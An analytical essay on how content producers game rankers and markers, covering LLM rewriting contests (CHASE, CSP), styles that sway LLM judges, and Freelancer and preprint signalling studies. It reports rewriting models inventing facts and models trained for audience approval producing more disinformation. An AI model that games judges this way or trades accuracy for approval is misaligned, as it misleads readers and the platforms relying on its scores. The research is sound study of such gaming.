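To check whether rewriting alone could explain the decline, Gao and colleagues ran a control in which the rewriter moved documents towards random targets. The link changed by +.001 in retail, +.014 in debate and −.036 in news, compared with −.047, −.065 and −.104 in the main experiment. This supports their explanation that adapting to the ranking caused most of the decline. But the control had only three runs per domain, and in debate its link was .009 before any rewriting, compared with .104 in the main experiment. That difference is larger than the .065 decline in debate in the main experiment.

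A separate audit of 3,472 rewrites found invented facts in 3.4 percent. Gao and colleagues think it unlikely that errors built up gradually, because the share of rewrites that passed the audit didn't fall over time. However, the audit compared each rewrite only with the version just before it, so errors could accumulate at a constant rate without lowering that share. A document that never won would go through about six rewrites. If each rewrite had an independent 3.4 percent chance of adding an invented fact, and later rewrites kept it, nearly one in five such documents would end up with at least one.

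The quality scores might miss such inventions, because the judge saw only the query and the current document. Three people rated a sample of 60 documents, and their scores agreed moderately with the judge's (rho = .58). To increase citations, the published instructions tell the rewriter to add phrases such as "according to [source]", but they also forbid new facts. A producer could add such phrases much more easily by ignoring that ban.

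The simulated producers had an unusually clear view of which texts ranked highest, and the ranker never changed. A real platform might retrain its ranker, as in the theory of performative prediction. Retraining could either restore the link between the ranking and the construct or give producers new features to imitate.

### Copying the winner

Producers in *CHASE* received a list of features, but real producers can also read their competitors' pages. In *CSP*, Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues (2025) had language models compete for 30 rounds. Each model received past rankings and its rivals' documents, then revised its own. The rankers were simpler systems that compared words or numerical representations of meaning, so the experiment tests language models as writers more than as rankers.

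Documents became more alike as the models copied the winners. In competitions among five copies of Google's Gemma model, about half of each round's documents eventually duplicated another. Students in an earlier seven-round competition also imitated winners, but their documents stayed more varied. Telling the models not to copy produced more distinct documents, but these were usually slightly worse and less relevant. Human raters saw no clear trend in quality in the four-player competitions and a marginal decline in the five-player ones.

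In *CHASE*, by contrast, documents hardly became more similar in meaning. Unlike copying a winner's sentences, matching its paragraph count doesn't change a document's subject matter. A platform that checked only for duplicate text could therefore miss the kind of adaptation that weakened the link in *CHASE*.

Dekel, Madmon and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems*, ask whether such competition ever settles down. In their model, a document is a point in space, and a publisher gains when an AI answer credits it but pays for moving away from its original content:

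u = r − λd

Here r is the publisher's share of the credit, d is the distance between its current and original documents, and λ is the penalty for each unit of distance. Publishers keep making any change that raises u.

How a platform divides the credit makes a large difference. Suppose five publishers are each 0.3 away from the answer, so each gets a fifth of the credit, and one considers moving to 0.1. With λ at 0.5, and ignoring any effect on the answer itself:

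- If the closest document takes all the credit, the publisher's share rises from 0.20 to 1. The gain of 0.80 exceeds the cost of any possible change, because distances never exceed 1.
- Under the steepest linear rule in the model, the share rises from 0.20 to 0.24. The move is worthwhile only if the new document is less than 0.08 from the original.

Under a winner-take-all rule, the simulations almost never settled. Dekel and colleagues prove that the linear rule always leads to a stable state if the platform draws on every publisher's document, but not if the platform uses only the closest few, as search systems usually do. Simulations that used every document also settled under a smoother rule that still favours the closest documents, although this rule can produce endless cycles if it favours them strongly enough.

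Stability didn't always help readers. In many of the simulations, the winner-takes-all rule gave them more relevant answers and sources, while publishers had to keep revising their documents. The model measures relevance by distance and doesn't account for truth, so a false document can be as close to the answer as an accurate one.

### Which styles sway language-model judges?

A producer doesn't need to copy a winner if some styles appeal to language models in general. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) lists several features that can raise the score a model gives an answer without improving the answer: greater length, polite or emotional wording, and references to authorities, even irrelevant or invented ones. This may be consistent with the experiment in which models put relevance ahead of references, because a reference may sway a model choosing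 between equally relevant answers but do little for an answer that is off the subject.

These preferences vary by model. *Judging the Judges* (2026) had five models compare answers with padded versions of the same answers. Three, including Llama, preferred the padded versions, Claude preferred the shorter ones, and GPT-4o had almost no preference. All five usually chose the longer answer when it was complete and the shorter one was not. Padding a comment could therefore raise its score on one platform and lower it on another.

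Language-model rankers also tend to favour text written by language models, according to research reviewed in *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (2025). A careful author who writes without a model could rank below an equally careful one who has a model polish the draft. In a feed ranked by respect or reasoning, this difference in rank would be another form of what Messick called construct-irrelevant variance.

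Judges can also overlook things that should matter. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites research in which models failed to react to important edits, and other research in which models that check citations accepted claims the cited sources didn't support. A trustworthiness score may therefore reward irrelevant citations even if it checks them.

### From usefulness to animosity

A rewrite can make a page more useful and so deserving of a higher rank, as when a shop adds the battery life to a description of headphones. Such additions may partly explain why quality rose in the retail domain of *CHASE*. Partisan animosity is different, because Jia and colleagues' measure is meant to capture how a post would affect its readers' attitudes. Making an attack on the courts calmer may not reduce that effect.

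The rewriting model in *CHASE* also had no message of its own to protect, whereas a political party will look for edits that improve its score while preserving its message. This is some reason to expect a construct score to lose its meaning faster than the winning profile did in *CHASE*. The party also has less to work out, because the AAPA prompts are public and its staff can run them on a draft before posting it. With generative AI, each attempt takes little effort.

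However, irrelevant features may influence a ranker less when it is asked about one defined attitude than when it is asked for the "most relevant and helpful" documents. Bold type and extra paragraphs probably do little to hide an insult. We therefore can't infer from the studies of AI search how large the effect would be for animosity, but they show that language models can learn what a ranker rewards and produce it.

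El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, come closer to the political case. They trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to write messages that a simulated audience preferred, then had GPT-4o check the messages for problems the audience hadn't been asked about. In the election task, populist rhetoric and disinformation both increased:

| Share of election messages | Before training | After training, two methods |
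|---|---|---|
| Qwen, populist rhetoric | 26.7% | 29.9–30.0% |
| Llama, populist rhetoric | 23.0% | 24.5–25.0% |
| Qwen, disinformation | 5.7% | 7.0–7.2% |
| Llama, disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |

Disinformation rose from 1.7 percent to as much as 4.8 percent of Qwen's social media posts, the paper's headline increase of 188.6 percent, but fell from 7.8 percent to between 5.5 and 6.6 percent of Llama's. Both models became more popular with the simulated audience, so greater popularity didn't always come with less accuracy. The experiment rewarded approval, though, and a ranking that penalised animosity might affect the same models differently.

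An equivalent of *CHASE* for animosity could start with political posts and rank them by their AAPA scores for 20 rounds. Some of the rewriting models would be given an aim, such as persuading readers that a governor should ignore a court ruling. Others would be told only to preserve the facts. As in *CHASE*, further groups would rewrite towards random targets or not at all. Because rankers differ so much, researchers would also need to repeat the experiment with several.

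Every few rounds, they would record the scores and apply the two checks from the proposed experiment on producers, measuring new readers' warmth towards the other party and asking people to judge what each post advocated. They would also look for false claims that weren't in the originals, and measure readers' support for obeying court rulings. If the posts with an aim scored the same as the others but left readers less willing to obey the courts, the ranking would have missed a difference it was supposed to detect.

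## What changes when generative AI makes markers cheap?

A producer with a language model can add citations, a courteous tone or an author biography to a text in seconds. A marker like these helps a platform identify careful producers only if they can add it with less effort than careless producers can. A language model saves both groups work, which can remove that difference.

### Spence's condition

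In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) worked out this condition for employers who can see applicants' education but not their ability. He called a characteristic a signal if applicants can change it, like education, and an index if they can't, like age. He argued that if a signal costs everyone the same, everyone who faces the same reward will invest in it equally, and employers will learn nothing from it.

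In his example, one group's work is worth 1 and another's is worth 2. A unit of education costs the first group 1 and the second group ½. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y units and 1 to anyone else:

- The less productive group stays away if 2 − y < 1, which means y > 1.
- The more productive group gets the education if 2 − y/2 > 1, which means y < 2.

Any education requirement between 1 and 2 units therefore separates the groups, even though education makes nobody more productive in this example. If a unit cost both groups 1, no requirement could separate them, because it would have to be both above 1 and below 1.

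Suppose a producer will do up to 10 minutes of extra work to have a post promoted in a feed, and promotion requires a marker, such as a source for the post's main claim. Adding one takes a careful producer 4 minutes, because she has already read the sources, and a careless producer 12, so only careful posts carry the marker. If an AI tool cuts both times to 1 minute, both producers add the marker and the platform can't tell them apart.

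The platform could ask for four markers instead of one:

| Cost of one marker (careful, careless) | Who supplies one | Who supplies four |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 12 | Careful producers | Nobody (16 and 48) |
| 1 and 3 | Everyone | Careful producers (4 and 12) |
| 1 and 1 | Everyone | Everyone (4 and 4) |

This works if AI cuts everyone's costs by the same proportion, but not if it makes them equal. With equal costs, all producers are willing to supply up to ten markers but no more. The earlier threshold of 25 links excluded careless producers at equal costs only because careful producers already had more links. A tool that drafts whole articles can remove that advantage too.

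Signalling can also leave all of Spence's applicants worse off. If half belong to each productivity group and nobody gets an education, the employer pays everyone the average, 1.5. With signalling, the less productive get 1 and the more productive get less than 1.5 after subtracting the cost of their education. Careful producers might likewise be glad to stop spending 4 on a marker. But Spence's calculation doesn't include anyone like a feed's readers, who lose if the platform promotes careless posts.

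### Cover letters on Freelancer.com

The best measurements come from a website where employers hire people for short online jobs. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs between January 2021 and July 2024. They had a language model score the applicants' letters, much as a platform would score posts for a construct. Five questions asked whether a letter engaged with the particular job, and four asked about general qualities such as clear English and a professional tone. The first five counted double, but a letter scored zero on them if it was nearly identical to another by the same worker.

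Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, raising the score by one standard deviation improved a worker's chances as much as asking for $25.67 less. By the spring and summer of 2024, that figure had fallen to $14.85. The effect per point of score fell by almost two-thirds.

The scores had been informative because they reflected effort. Workers who spent longer between opening a job post and applying tended to write higher-scoring letters and were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Workers spent only about a minute and a half on average, so even a marker that takes little effort can be informative if careless people won't make that effort.

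In April 2023 the site introduced a tool that writes the letter. Letters from the tool scored 11.9 out of 18 on average, compared with 5.2 for all letters before ChatGPT. Among the tool's letters, those that took longer scored lower. By 2024 a hired worker's letter score no longer predicted a five-star rating. This finding rests on only 1,659 hires, but its margin of error rules out a relationship close to the earlier one. Effort still predicted good work almost as well as before, but employers could no longer infer effort from the letter.

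The letters' scores varied more than before, whereas in the simple model the letters would all become alike. But the differences in score no longer meant much. A platform could easily miss this kind of failure, because its ranker would still produce a wide range of scores.

Even before ChatGPT, the four general questions had no significant effect on hiring. A worker can write one polished letter and reuse it for every job, so polish takes almost no effort per application. An author biography that a publisher attaches to every article has the same weakness, with or without AI.

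Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the launch of the same tool in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, using 5.8 million applications from 2023 and a simpler measure of tailoring, the keyword overlap between letter and job post. After the launch, the link between tailoring and hearing back from the employer weakened by 52 percent overall, by 70 percent for letters written with the tool and by 36 percent for other letters. Some of those other letters may have been written with ChatGPT, but employers couldn't see who had used the tool, so people who tailored their own letters probably also lost some of the benefit.

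Workers who spent more time editing the tool's drafts got more job offers. In Galdin and Silbert's data, however, AI-written letters that took longer tended to score lower, even among letters by the same worker. If these workers also spent the extra time editing, a ranking based on that score would demote the letters that employers preferred.

Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which letters carry no information. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. The total value to workers and employers fell by only 1 percent, partly because nobody had to spend time on letters. Cui and colleagues, who observed the real market, found no change in overall hiring or job completion. The harm may therefore fall mostly on good workers, with little loss to the market as a whole. Feeds could fare worse, because employers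 in the simulation paid less able workers lower wages, but nothing similar compensates readers for a careless article.

### Complex prose in scientific papers

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a similar breakdown in research writing. Their *Science* paper, *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, covers 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. They identified probable AI use by comparing the words in each abstract with those in abstracts from before 2023 and in GPT-3.5's rewrites of those earlier abstracts.

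The marker here was complex prose, with long sentences and long words. The proxy for quality was whether a preprint posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI use, but with a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. The same reversal appeared for promotional language, and in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a leading machine-learning conference.

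If complex prose now takes every author the same effort, that would explain why complexity stopped being a good sign, but not why it became a bad one. Authors with weak results may rely more on AI, or reviewers may recognise machine-written prose and dislike it. The detector also tends to miss authors who edit the AI's text heavily, so the papers it flags may come disproportionately from careless users. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established causation.

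After researchers began using AI, they also posted 36 to 60 percent more preprints than similar researchers who hadn't, depending on the archive. Editors therefore have to assess more papers with one less shortcut.

### News, posts and reviews

Comparable measurements for news articles, social media posts and reviews don't seem to exist yet. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, ran AI detectors on 274,411 Reddit posts. The share of AI-written posts rose by only 2 to 3 percentage points more in communities where people ask for information than in hobby communities. But this measures only how common AI-written posts are, and a marker can lose its meaning even in a community with few of them if most of those posts come from careless people who use the marker.

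*The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (2026) warns that AI makes convincing fake product reviews far cheaper to produce in bulk, which could make all reviews less useful.

Readers may be slower than employers to stop trusting a marker. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) reports that people still form overly positive impressions of others from their written messages, even though AI use is widespread. Employers learn whether the people they hire can do the job, and Cui and colleagues found that experienced employers discounted tailored letters the most. Readers of a courteous, well-sourced post rarely learn whether its author was careful. A ranker trained on these readers' judgements may keep rewarding a marker that no longer means anything.

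Researchers could test this by having fact-checkers rate the accuracy of posts from 2021 and 2026 with any source links hidden. They would then compare the accuracy gap between posts with and without links in each year.

### One-click videos

Faster production also increases the amount of content a platform has to sort. After Claude Opus 5.5 was released in September 2026, people began asking the model for programs that draw explainer videos frame by frame. In *After One-Click Video*, Zou and Xu (2026) report that Zou's team used to need five days to make a five-minute science video, but can now make three to five a day and could make twenty a day without quality checks.

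Zou and Xu use a toy model to study how this affects platforms that test new videos on small audiences. At first, 5 percent of new videos are good. The platform shows each video to 100 viewers, and videos that do well advance to 500 viewers and then to 2,500. The total number of test viewers in each round is fixed, so if producers make three times as many videos, each one gets a third as many viewers.

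If the added videos are ordinary, nearly everything in the top pool is still good after a threefold increase in supply. At ten times the original supply, the good share falls to about 12 percent. But if producers build the added videos to pass the tests, a threefold increase cuts the good share to about 7 percent. This figure holds if the number of good videos stays the same and every added video just meets the bar on whatever the tests measure. Zou and Xu chose the other numbers for illustration and didn't calibrate them to any platform.

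Suppose 300 new videos arrive where there used to be 100. Five are good, 95 are ordinary and 200 are built to pass. If all five good videos reach the top pool and make up 7 percent of it, the pool also contains about 66 others.

A construct score would avoid part of this problem, because an LLM can score all 300 videos without using any viewer's time. The score wouldn't help with the 200 if their producers had written them to score well. The model's predictions about good videos may be too pessimistic, since AI also speeds up careful producers like Zou's team, and a real platform would probably change its tests once they stopped working.

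Zou and Xu argue that the difficulty of making a video used to act as a first filter, with no one having to screen anything. Some publishers have already had to set limits of their own. One science fiction magazine closed submissions in February 2023 after blocking more than 500 machine-generated stories in twenty days, and Amazon later limited self-publishing accounts to three new books a day.

### Putting a cost back

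An entry fee is the most direct replacement. Suppose a platform charges 20 cents a post. A spammer who earns 10 cents a post loses money, while an author who earns $5 barely notices the fee. But a volunteer who earns nothing from a neighbourhood newsletter also has to pay it. The fee would hardly deter the Social Design Agency, which spent about $2.75 on each click.

Zhu, Xie and Cheung (2025), in *Entry Barriers in Content Markets*, study fees that a platform charges creators and adds to their rewards. In one example, three creators compete for prizes of ½, ½ and 0, and an item of quality q costs q to make. The platform charges each creator ½ and uses the money to raise the prizes to 1½, ½ and ½. The fee excludes nobody, because even the creator in last place gets it back. The expected quality of the best item rises from 0.45 to 0.6 because the top prize is bigger, although average quality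 stays at one third.

In another version, creators share a fixed reward in proportion to the quality of their work, and fees can drive some of them out. In a simulation with 30 creators, any fee lowered the total quality of what they made. A modest fee raised measures that give more weight to the best items, but a large one lowered those too. The creators who found quality hardest to produce left first, and they could include careful people with few resources.

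Zhu and colleagues assume that the platform can observe quality. If the platform used a construct score instead, the bigger prize would go to whoever scored highest, so a fee could increase the reward for gaming the score.

Another approach is to make copying less profitable. According to *YouTube updates Shorts algorithm to put more focus on original content* (Hutchinson, 2026), YouTube announced on October 1 that its recommendations for short videos would favour original material and reduce the reach of re-uploads that add nothing. The change is aimed at accounts that mostly repost other people's videos, but it could also hurt archivists or fans whose main contribution is finding good clips. However, a video generated with one click isn't a re-upload. YouTube also accepts commentary as an original addition, and commentary is among the easiest things for a language model to write. The rule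 therefore discourages copying but does little about new material that is easy to generate.

A third possibility is to make authors show that they understand their work. For example, a mathematics conference could allow each author at most five submissions and require a public video of an author explaining each paper.

The video would come close to meeting Spence's condition. Someone who understands a proof might record an explanation in an hour, while someone who doesn't would first have to learn it or risk public embarrassment. This gap would narrow if authors read out scripts written by a model. Videos would also be harder to make for authors who stammer or speak English hesitantly, however well they understand their proofs. The cap would mainly restrict prolific authors and would not stop a newcomer with one weak paper.

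Some programmers who review code for shared projects already test contributors' understanding. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed reviewers about code changes that contributors had written with AI and proposed to a project. When reviewers suspected that a contributor had no lasting interest in the project, 55.6 percent asked the contributor to demonstrate understanding before they reviewed the change. Professional replies to early feedback strongly influenced 82.4 percent of reviewers, and evidence of testing strongly influenced 81.2 percent. An active profile on GitHub, which hosts much of this work, strongly influenced only 23.4 percent.

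Such exchanges take up the reviewer's time as well as the contributor's, and a platform can't question the author of every post. It could get some of the same effect by checking a random sample of posts and penalising false markers. Careless producers would then be penalised more than careful ones, even if markers took no effort to produce. AI agents can also answer questions on a contributor's behalf, so replies may come to require as little effort as descriptions already do.

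### The case for cheap markers

Expensive markers also kept out some careful producers. Earlier, ten careful publishers without research staff paid twice as much for each link as their competitors. Writing in a second language can create a similar disadvantage, which AI reduces.

Kusumegi and colleagues estimated that researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions posted 43 to 89 percent more preprints after adopting AI, depending on the archive, compared with 24 to 46 percent more for researchers with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. On Freelancer.com, workers who had tailored their letters least improved most when they gained access to the tool. In *Large language models reshape the language of science*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a sharp rise in complex vocabulary in 2024 across 21.36 million abstracts, with the greatest change among scholars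 working in non-native English contexts. They suggest that AI may let more people take part in scientific publishing while making the results harder for the public to read.

These gains are real, but cheap markers help careless producers as well. Suppose 80 careful producers write fluently, 20 careful ones write in a second language, and 100 are careless. Promotion is again worth 10. A marker costs the three groups 4, 11 and 12, so only the first group supplies it, and the platform promotes all 80 of their posts. AI then cuts every cost to 1. Everyone supplies the marker, and the platform picks 80 of the 200 posts at random:

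| Producers | Promoted before AI | Promoted after AI, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 80 careful, fluent | 80 | 32 |
| 20 careful, second language | 0 | 8 |
| 100 careless | 0 | 40 |

The second-language writers now reach readers they didn't reach before, but half of the posts readers see are now careless. The result would be better if AI also improved the posts, as it may have done in the retail part of *CHASE*, where quality rose. A clear explanation or a source that supports the claim is useful to readers even if it took little effort to produce.

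The newcomers' gains may not last if platforms and editors rely more on reputation. After the AI tool arrived on Freelancer.com, the link between a worker's reputation score and hearing back from employers grew 22 percent stronger, which Cui and colleagues note could favour established workers. Reputation is also a poor substitute for the lost information. Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and everything else employers could see about a worker, apart from the letter and the price, explained only about 3 percent of the variation in ability. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors may similarly turn to authors' pedigrees and institutions. A researcher in Hanoi who can now write polished English could then still lose out to one from a better-known university.

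## How can genuine improvement be told from gaming?

A politician who deletes an insult from a post makes the post more civil, whatever the motive, because the insult was part of what made it uncivil. A citation is only evidence of accuracy, so a publisher can add one without making the article more accurate.

### What if only the marker changes?

Social scientists distinguish between reflective and formative measures. In a reflective measure, the construct causes the indicators. Depression causes poor sleep, for example, but ticking a better answer on the questionnaire doesn't make a patient less depressed. *Depicting patient-reported outcome measures within directed acyclic graphs* explains that in a formative measure, the indicators make up the construct, so changing an indicator changes the construct too. Kruasom (2026), in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models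 in social science research*, suggests asking what happens if you leave an indicator out. Dropping a formative indicator can change what the measure covers, whereas dropping a reflective one may make the measure less reliable.

For ranking, we can imagine an edit that changes one marker and nothing else:

| Construct | Marker | Result of changing only the marker |
|---|---|---|
| Incivility | An insult | Without it, the post is less uncivil |
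| Verifiability | A link to a source for the claim | With it, readers can check the claim |
| Accuracy | A link to a source for the claim | The claim is as true or false as before |
| Good faith | "I'd love to understand your view" | The author is as sincere or insincere as before |
| Effect on readers' partisan animosity | An insult | Depends on how readers react |

Jia and colleagues' measure is about how a post affects its readers. An insult is a possible cause of readers' animosity rather than part of it, so only evidence from readers can show whether deleting insults improves a post by that measure.

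When a politician deletes an insult only to gain reach, readers of the post still see one fewer insult, even though the politician hasn't become more civil. The motive matters only if the platform says it rewards respect as an attitude.

Another objection is that people can insult each other without using any word on a list, which is a good reason to distinguish the insult from the classifier's evidence for it. A writer who replaces a slur with a code word that readers understand removes that evidence but is still insulting someone. Even a construct made up of what readers see can therefore be gamed.

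A platform might also try to make gaming count as improvement by defining "trustworthy" as "has an author biography". Statistics can't show that this definition is wrong. Kruasom points out that the same construct name can call for different kinds of measure, and that a good statistical fit doesn't show which is right. *A widely used corporate digital-transformation index is not fully measurement-invariant* likewise concludes that its data can't settle whether the index, which counts words in company documents, is reflective or formative. The definition has to come from the purpose of the ranking. If a platform tells readers that it promotes sources they can rely on, an author biography is only evidence of trustworthiness. The platform should write the definition down before launch, so that it can't later choose whichever definition makes its results look best.

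### Easier words, no better understood

Readability formulas show how a marker can predict a quality without producing it. They estimate how hard a text is from features such as word and sentence length, and they predict fairly well how much readers will understand of existing texts. Duffy and U'Ren (1982), in *The Role of Word Difficulty and Sentence Length in Text Comprehension*, tested whether improving a text's score also improves readers' understanding.

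Researchers took eight passages from a standard reading test and simplified the words, the sentences or both. Simplifying both lowered the estimated difficulty from a school grade level of 11.3 to 5.5. In five experiments, Navy recruits then answered questions about the passages or filled in missing words. Simplification made no practical difference to comprehension except when weaker readers had to learn the text before seeing the questions. Those readers understood more, but only with the version that simplified the words alone, which had lowered the estimated grade level least.

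Duffy and U'Ren suggest that conscientious writers use simple words, organise their material well and give examples. Word length would then predict comprehension partly because short words tend to accompany these other habits. The people who rewrote the passages followed sensible rules in good faith, yet they raised the score without making the texts easier to understand. A higher score without better quality therefore does not prove that anyone meant to deceive.

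### Where producers spend their time

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, treat improving and gaming as competing uses of time. A producer divides a fixed number of hours between activities, each of which raises some features of the work. The platform sees only these features and combines them into a score.

Suppose an hour of padding adds 3 citations to an article, while an hour of reporting adds 1 citation and 1 unit of accuracy, as verified by readers. If each citation earns c points and each unit of accuracy earns a points, padding brings 3c points an hour and reporting brings c + a. Producers will report only if c + a > 3c, which means a > 2c. Accuracy has to count more than twice as much as citations:

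| Points for accuracy, if a citation earns 1 | Ten hours of padding | Ten hours of reporting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 20 |
| 2 | 30 | 30 |
| 3 | 30 | 40 |

Suppose producers can also fake the verification by asking friends to vouch for articles without reading them. If an hour of this adds 1.2 units of apparent accuracy, reporting is still the best use of a producer's time as long as accuracy counts between two and five times as much as citations. Above five, producers switch to recruiting friends.

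If an hour of recruiting adds 2 units of apparent accuracy, no weights will make reporting the better use of a producer's time. A producer can get 1 citation from 20 minutes of padding and 1 unit of apparent accuracy from 30 minutes of recruiting, which matches the result of an hour of reporting in 50 minutes.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove a general version of this result. A platform can get producers to spend all their time on an activity unless some mix of other activities would produce features at least as good in less time. They also prove that if any scoring rule in which raising a feature never lowers the score works, a simple weighted sum works too. A platform that can't find suitable weights therefore needs an indicator that is harder to fake, since a more complicated formula of this kind won't solve the problem.

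The platform must also know how much an hour of each activity achieves, and this varies between producers. A blogger with few contacts might gain 1 citation and only 0.2 units of accuracy from an hour of reporting. That blogger will pad unless accuracy counts more than ten times as much as citations. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the model to pass-or-fail decisions and to people who don't fully understand the rule.

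### Why designing good incentives takes causal knowledge

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, define improvement by its effect on the quality itself:

I(f) = average quality after people respond to rule f − average quality before

A ranking rule f counts as encouraging improvement if I(f), the average change in quality it causes, is above zero, and as encouraging gaming otherwise. Because I(f) is an average, a rule can pass this test even when most people game it. For example, if a reward for source links leads 40 careless authors to check their facts and 60 others to just add links, average quality still rises.

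Their main example is an employer who favours software engineers who contribute a lot to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better engineers, the rule encourages applicants to improve. If skilled engineers just tend to contribute more, extra contributions won't make anyone more skilled. Data from before the employer introduced the rule may look the same in both cases. Source links raise the same problem, because looking for sources may make authors more accurate, or accurate authors may just be more likely to link to them.

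Miller and colleagues prove that a general method for designing good incentives would have to tell these cases apart. Imagine a program that takes data and the costs of changing each feature, then either finds a rule that encourages improvement or correctly reports that none exists. Someone who knows that links and accuracy are directly connected, but not which affects the other, could use the program to find out:

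1. Tell the program that changing links costs nothing and changing anything else costs too much to be worthwhile.
2. Ask it for a rule that improves accuracy.
3. If it finds one, links affect accuracy. If it finds none, accuracy affects links.

Repeating this for every connected pair of variables would reveal which one affects the other, something that generally can't be learned just by observing people. The proof assumes that wherever one variable affects another, some change to the first would improve the second.

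Even so, good incentives may be possible, and finding them may not take too much computing. Miller and colleagues say that their results are not "hardness results per se". The imagined program has to handle every possible set of costs, while a platform needs only one rule that works for its own producers, and it might choose a good one by luck.

A platform can also learn about causes by running experiments. It could ask randomly chosen authors to add sources and have fact-checkers compare their next posts with those of other authors. *Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (2020) argues that controlling the decision rule can help discover causes, and *Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction* (2023) gives methods for choosing a series of rules so that people's responses reveal what affects what.

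Rewarding a feature that doesn't cause quality can also encourage improvement, so the proof doesn't mean that a platform should reward only features that do. Suppose links don't affect accuracy but are quicker to add when an author has already opened the source to check a figure. Rewarding links may then lead authors to check more figures. Miller and colleagues give a mathematical example in which a rule that uses only a non-causal feature encourages improvement, because changing that feature together with a causal one is easier than changing it alone.

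*Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) objects that causal models overstate how much control people have, because they assume that anyone with the resources to change a feature can set it to any value. In practice, people often try to change something and fail. This objection applies more to the quality of writing than to its markers. Authors therefore have another reason to choose the marker, because they can be sure of adding a link but a day of reporting may turn up nothing.

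### Producers who can both game and improve

A platform can sometimes push producers towards improvement by removing the easier way to qualify. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2022) studies a decision-maker who offers several criteria for qualifying but can't see how anyone meets them. Each person chooses the criterion that is easiest for them to meet. Meeting a criterion involves real improvement for some people but not for others.

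Suppose promotion is worth 10, and a platform promotes articles that either have ten source links or publish the documents behind the story:

| Producer | Ten links | Published documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Costs 2, no improvement | Costs 6, real improvement |
| Ben | Costs 3, real improvement | Costs 12, so not worthwhile |

If the platform accepts both, Ana adds links without improving her article, and Ben improves his. If it accepts only documents, Ana improves her article and Ben gives up. The platform then no longer promotes an unimproved article, but it loses Ben's improvement.

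Ahmadi and colleagues give an efficient way to promote as many deserving producers as possible without promoting any undeserving ones. The platform can start with every criterion, delete any that a producer would choose to meet by gaming, and repeat with the criteria that remain. If it is willing to promote a few undeserving producers, finding the best set of criteria becomes computationally hard. The method requires the platform to know which criteria lead each producer to improve. The paper also shows how the platform can learn this from experience, but only if it can find out afterwards whether each producer it promoted was deserving.

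*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about thresholds. When improvement is within reach, a threshold set without accounting for gaming leads many unqualified people to manipulate their features. A higher threshold that accounts for gaming leads most of them to improve, because only improvement will get them accepted. In an earlier model, a high threshold had the opposite effect because it also rejected people who had improved.

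### Finding gaming in medical records

Some of the best work on detecting gaming is about American health insurance. Under Medicare Advantage, the government pays private insurers more for sicker patients, so insurers have a reason to report extra diagnoses.

Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024), in *Who's Gaming the System?*, assume that each insurer chooses the diagnosis rate d that maximises

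R(d) − λc(d − d*)

Here R is the payment, d* is the true rate, c is the cost of exaggerating and λ is the insurer's reluctance to game. In the paper's example, an insurer with a true rate of 5 percent and a λ of 10 reports 10 percent, while one with a true rate of 12 percent and a λ of 30 reports about 14 percent. The first insurer exaggerates more even though it reports less illness.

Chang and colleagues prove that λ can't be calculated from the reports, because outsiders can't see the true rates. Insurers can still be ranked by estimating what each would have reported for the same patients. The first insurer would report 17 percent for the second insurer's patients. Similarly, a platform could compare how two newspapers cover the same court ruling, so that it doesn't mistake a paper that covers angrier subjects for one that games the ranking.

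Chang and colleagues simulated data for 20 insurers and checked how many of the five worst offenders an investigator would find by auditing seven. When patients differed a lot between insurers, a causal method found 86 percent and a method that looks for unusual records found 52 percent. Ranking insurers by how much they reported could do worse than choosing at random. When patients were similar across insurers, the causal method had no clear advantage.

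The test on real data is much weaker. Private insurers' claims weren't widely available, so Chang and colleagues used records of 37,893 people in the government's own Medicare plan and treated each state as one producer. States that ranked higher for gaming diabetes diagnoses tended to have more for-profit healthcare providers, which researchers already suspected of exaggerating. But the strongest of these correlations was only 0.29 (p = 0.036), and the team had compared the ranking with 104 statistics. Chance alone would produce about four correlations at least that strong.

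The method also attributes all remaining differences between insurers to gaming, so an insurer that finds more illness because its doctors are more thorough would appear to be gaming.

Zapzalka, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Misreporting in the Presence of Genuine Modification*, use what happens to patients later to tell genuine changes from misreporting. Severe malnutrition raises a patient's risk of dying, but a false diagnosis of it doesn't. If the patients an insurer reports as severely malnourished die less often than patients with the condition should, some of the reports are probably false.

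For publishers, the equivalent might be a label saying that an expert reviewed the article. Suppose that, before the label affected ranking, expert review reduced the share of articles with serious errors by 20 percentage points. After ranking starts to favour labelled articles, that share is only 8 points lower among one publisher's labelled articles than among its unlabelled ones. If review works equally well for all the publisher's articles, and the publisher labels every article that an expert has reviewed, then (20 − 8)/20, or 60 percent, of its labels are false.

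Zapzalka and colleagues tested their method on people who had moved from the government's plan to private insurers. As a check, they included diagnoses that bring insurers no extra money. The estimated rate of false reports was close to zero for these, but clearly above zero for two diagnoses that do affect payment. Of the five insurers they examined separately, two had rates significantly above zero.

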